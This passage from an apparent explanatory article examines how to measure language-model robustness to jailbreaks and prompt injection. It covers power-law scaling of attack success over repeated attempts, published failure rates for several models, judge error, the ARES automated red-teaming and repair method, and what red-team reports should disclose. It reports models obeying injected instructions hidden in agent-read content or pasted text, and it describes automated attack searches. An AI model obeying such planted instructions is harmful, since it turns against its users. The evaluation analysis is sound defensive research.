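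The forecasting method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and that the highest probabilities in the sample already follow the straight line it extrapolates. Attackers who adapt to the model violate the first assumption. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only for query volumes up to about a thousand times the number of test queries.

A related question is what happens when an attacker makes more attempts on the same prompts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, started from a puzzle. For one prompt, the chance that k independent attempts all fail shrinks exponentially with k. Across a whole set of prompts, however, the success rate often approaches 100% much more slowly, along a power law:

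−ln(share of prompts broken after k attempts) ≈ a·k^(−b)

Here a and b are constants for a given model and set of prompts. The share of prompts broken approaches 100% slowly because some prompts almost never work. Easy prompts break early, leaving harder ones. If success rates per attempt are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, ten attempts break 91% of prompts and 100 attempts break 99%. If every prompt worked half the time, ten attempts would break 99.9%. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that a power law with exponent b appears only if the density of prompts with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) for p near zero.

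In data from jailbreak attempts on 159 prompts, most models fitted this pattern. Llama 3 8B did not, because at least one attempt succeeded on every prompt within the budget. It had no group of nearly unbreakable prompts, so its success rate rose faster than any power law.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest first estimating the distribution of success rates, then calculating the curve from it. On artificial data with a known answer, this method had about a tenth of the error of fitting the curve directly. But a prompt that works once in a million attempts and one that never works look identical after 1,000 attempts, so the tester has to assume the shape of the distribution near zero.

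Figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show how much that assumption matters. According to VentureBeat, attacks on the model in a graphical interface without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have passed 99% by the 24th, so some scenarios must be much harder than others. Two distributions of success rates across scenarios fit both figures but give different predictions for 2,000 attempts. A smooth spread (a beta distribution) predicts 89%, while a distribution in which 21.4% of scenarios are unbreakable and each attempt on the rest succeeds 22.6% of the time predicts that the rate would stay at 78.6%.

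Both methods also assume that the attacker stays the same, so neither covers strategies that it never tries or that the search has pruned.

### How strong are published robustness claims?

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, meaning attacks placed in the chat itself. This figure is one attacker's success rate per attempt, calculated as successful attacks divided by queries to the target, in scenarios held out from GPT-Red's training. If every scenario had the same rate and attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 1,400 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once.

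When GPT-Red hid instructions in content that an agent reads, its attacks on Sol succeeded 3.77% of the time, about 75 times the rate for direct attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). At that rate, about 18 attempts give an even chance of at least one success. Sol did worse on these attacks than the two smaller models in its family, which had rates of 3.32% and 2.94%.

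OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so the test measures resistance to an attacker whose methods the model had already seen. The improvement may well carry over to other attackers, but the 0.05% figure doesn't estimate how often they would succeed. One class of attack can also succeed far more often than the average. Wallace and colleagues report that the success rate of attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning fell from above 95% on GPT-5.1 to below 10% on Sol, which could still be far above 0.05%.

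At such low rates, the judge's mistakes can greatly distort the measured failure rate. If the judge wrongly flags one safe reply in 2,000, a model that never fails would have a measured rate of 0.05%. If the judge instead misses half of all failures, a true rate of 0.1% would be measured as 0.05%.

Fixed sets of attacks can make a model look even more robust. Sol scored a perfect 1.000 on known injections against connectors, which link the model to outside services, and 0.910 on stronger versions aimed at search and function calls. OpenAI is more cautious about its jailbreak results, which it calls directional and expects to vary more when attackers have larger budgets.

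The system card also says that OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, but GPU-hours don't convert directly into coverage. That much compute would allow about 4.2 billion attempts if each took as much GPU time as AutoPI's, or 175 million if each took as much as PIMiner's. Neither total would show how the attempts were divided among strategies.

A clean result can also be limited to a single deployment. The software developer Simon Willison described a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts failed to make an email agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 leak a secret. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate would be 0.05%. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts on the same model all failed in a restricted coding environment, while single attempts in the graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. A claim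 about "Opus 4.6" that omits the setting would therefore be misleading.

The security firm Gray Swan reported that in its three-week prompt-injection competition, 464 people made over 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios and succeeded 8,648 times. That averages about 510 attempts per model-scenario pair, more than the 299 needed to detect a 1% rate. But participants chose their own targets and presumably repeated their favourite tricks, so some pairs may have had fewer than 299 independent attempts.

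Damianakis and Psounis cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon report to support stating the attempt budget behind each robustness figure. Anthropic says it deliberately gives the attackers in some of its tests knowledge of the scenario and many tries. The results are therefore poor estimates of the risk from a typical attacker, who knows less and may get caught. They aren't upper limits on risk either, since someone could use a method outside the test. In the Gemini comparison, restricting the attacker to one technique revealed weaknesses that the general search had missed.

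Anthropic's Opus 5.5 card also reports that training early versions to recognise injections in tool results made them more likely to obey instructions planted in text that a user pastes. A test confined to tool results would have shown only an improvement. Google rewards its red-teaming system for finding new manipulation techniques, but Damianakis and Psounis point out that Google has not published its partition or coverage figures, so outsiders cannot check what the search reached.

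### Does ARES repair the whole system?

In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) make the broader claim of comprehensive safety for the whole system. They describe a method that finds weaknesses in a chatbot and in its *reward model*, the model that scores replies during training, and then repairs both.

ARES builds each test from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic, and at first chooses these components evenly. After the warm-up, each success multiplies the weight of the components that produced it by up to 1.4 and also raises the weight of their categories. In a category of 20 equally likely components, four successes with the highest scores would raise one component's share from 5% to the cap of about 15%. Liang and colleagues found that stronger reinforcement risked collapsing the search onto a few combinations, while weaker reinforcement concentrated it slowly.

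The cap and the category weights protect some variety, but the rule still sends attempts to what has already worked. The repair then trains both models on the failures the search found. A combination that received few attempts contributes few examples, so failures the search missed can also go unrepaired.

A filter adds another gap in coverage. ARES is designed to generate harmful requests that look innocent, but it keeps only those that another model, ShieldGemma, classifies as harmful, so it is most likely to discard the best-disguised requests.

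If the failure rate fell sharply after the repair, that would be good evidence that the models improved on the tests used to measure it. To justify the word "comprehensive", Liang and colleagues would need enough attempts on every combination they claim to cover, and a new test by an attacker that was not used in the repair. Even then, the claim would apply only to the components they listed.

### What should a report disclose?

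Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the documents described how the trials depended on each other. Developers already have much of the missing information, so they could easily publish it.

The table lists the minimum a reader needs to judge a coverage claim, with AutoPI's full sweep of AgentDojo as an example.

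| Disclosure | AutoPI's full sweep |
|---|---|
| Allocation rule | The stock injection, then 132 sub-techniques in a fixed order, then up to three rewrites of each failed line |
| Stopping rule | First success, or 529 attempts per scenario |
| Attempts per cell | 305,400 in total and up to four per sub-technique in each scenario, with fewer scenarios for those late in the order |
| What the search pruned or skipped | No sub-technique dropped on its score, but unusable lines discarded and everything after a first success untried |
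| Partition | Six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques, with one requested per injection |
| Judge error | Success checked by the benchmark's program; 89% of a single labelling call's sub-technique labels correct |

A coverage claim needs more than the totals in the third row. A report should give the number of attempts for every cell, including cells with no successes, and the number of separate scenarios or campaigns those attempts came from. Otherwise a reader can't tell a technique that failed 1,000 times from one the search barely tried.

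The report should also give judge error separately for each target and attack method, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend. For each pruned branch, it should give the score that triggered the cut and how many attempts came before it.

Testers have to plan these records before the run. Chouldechova and colleagues often couldn't correct a published comparison because the logs were not detailed enough, so they had to run their own experiments.
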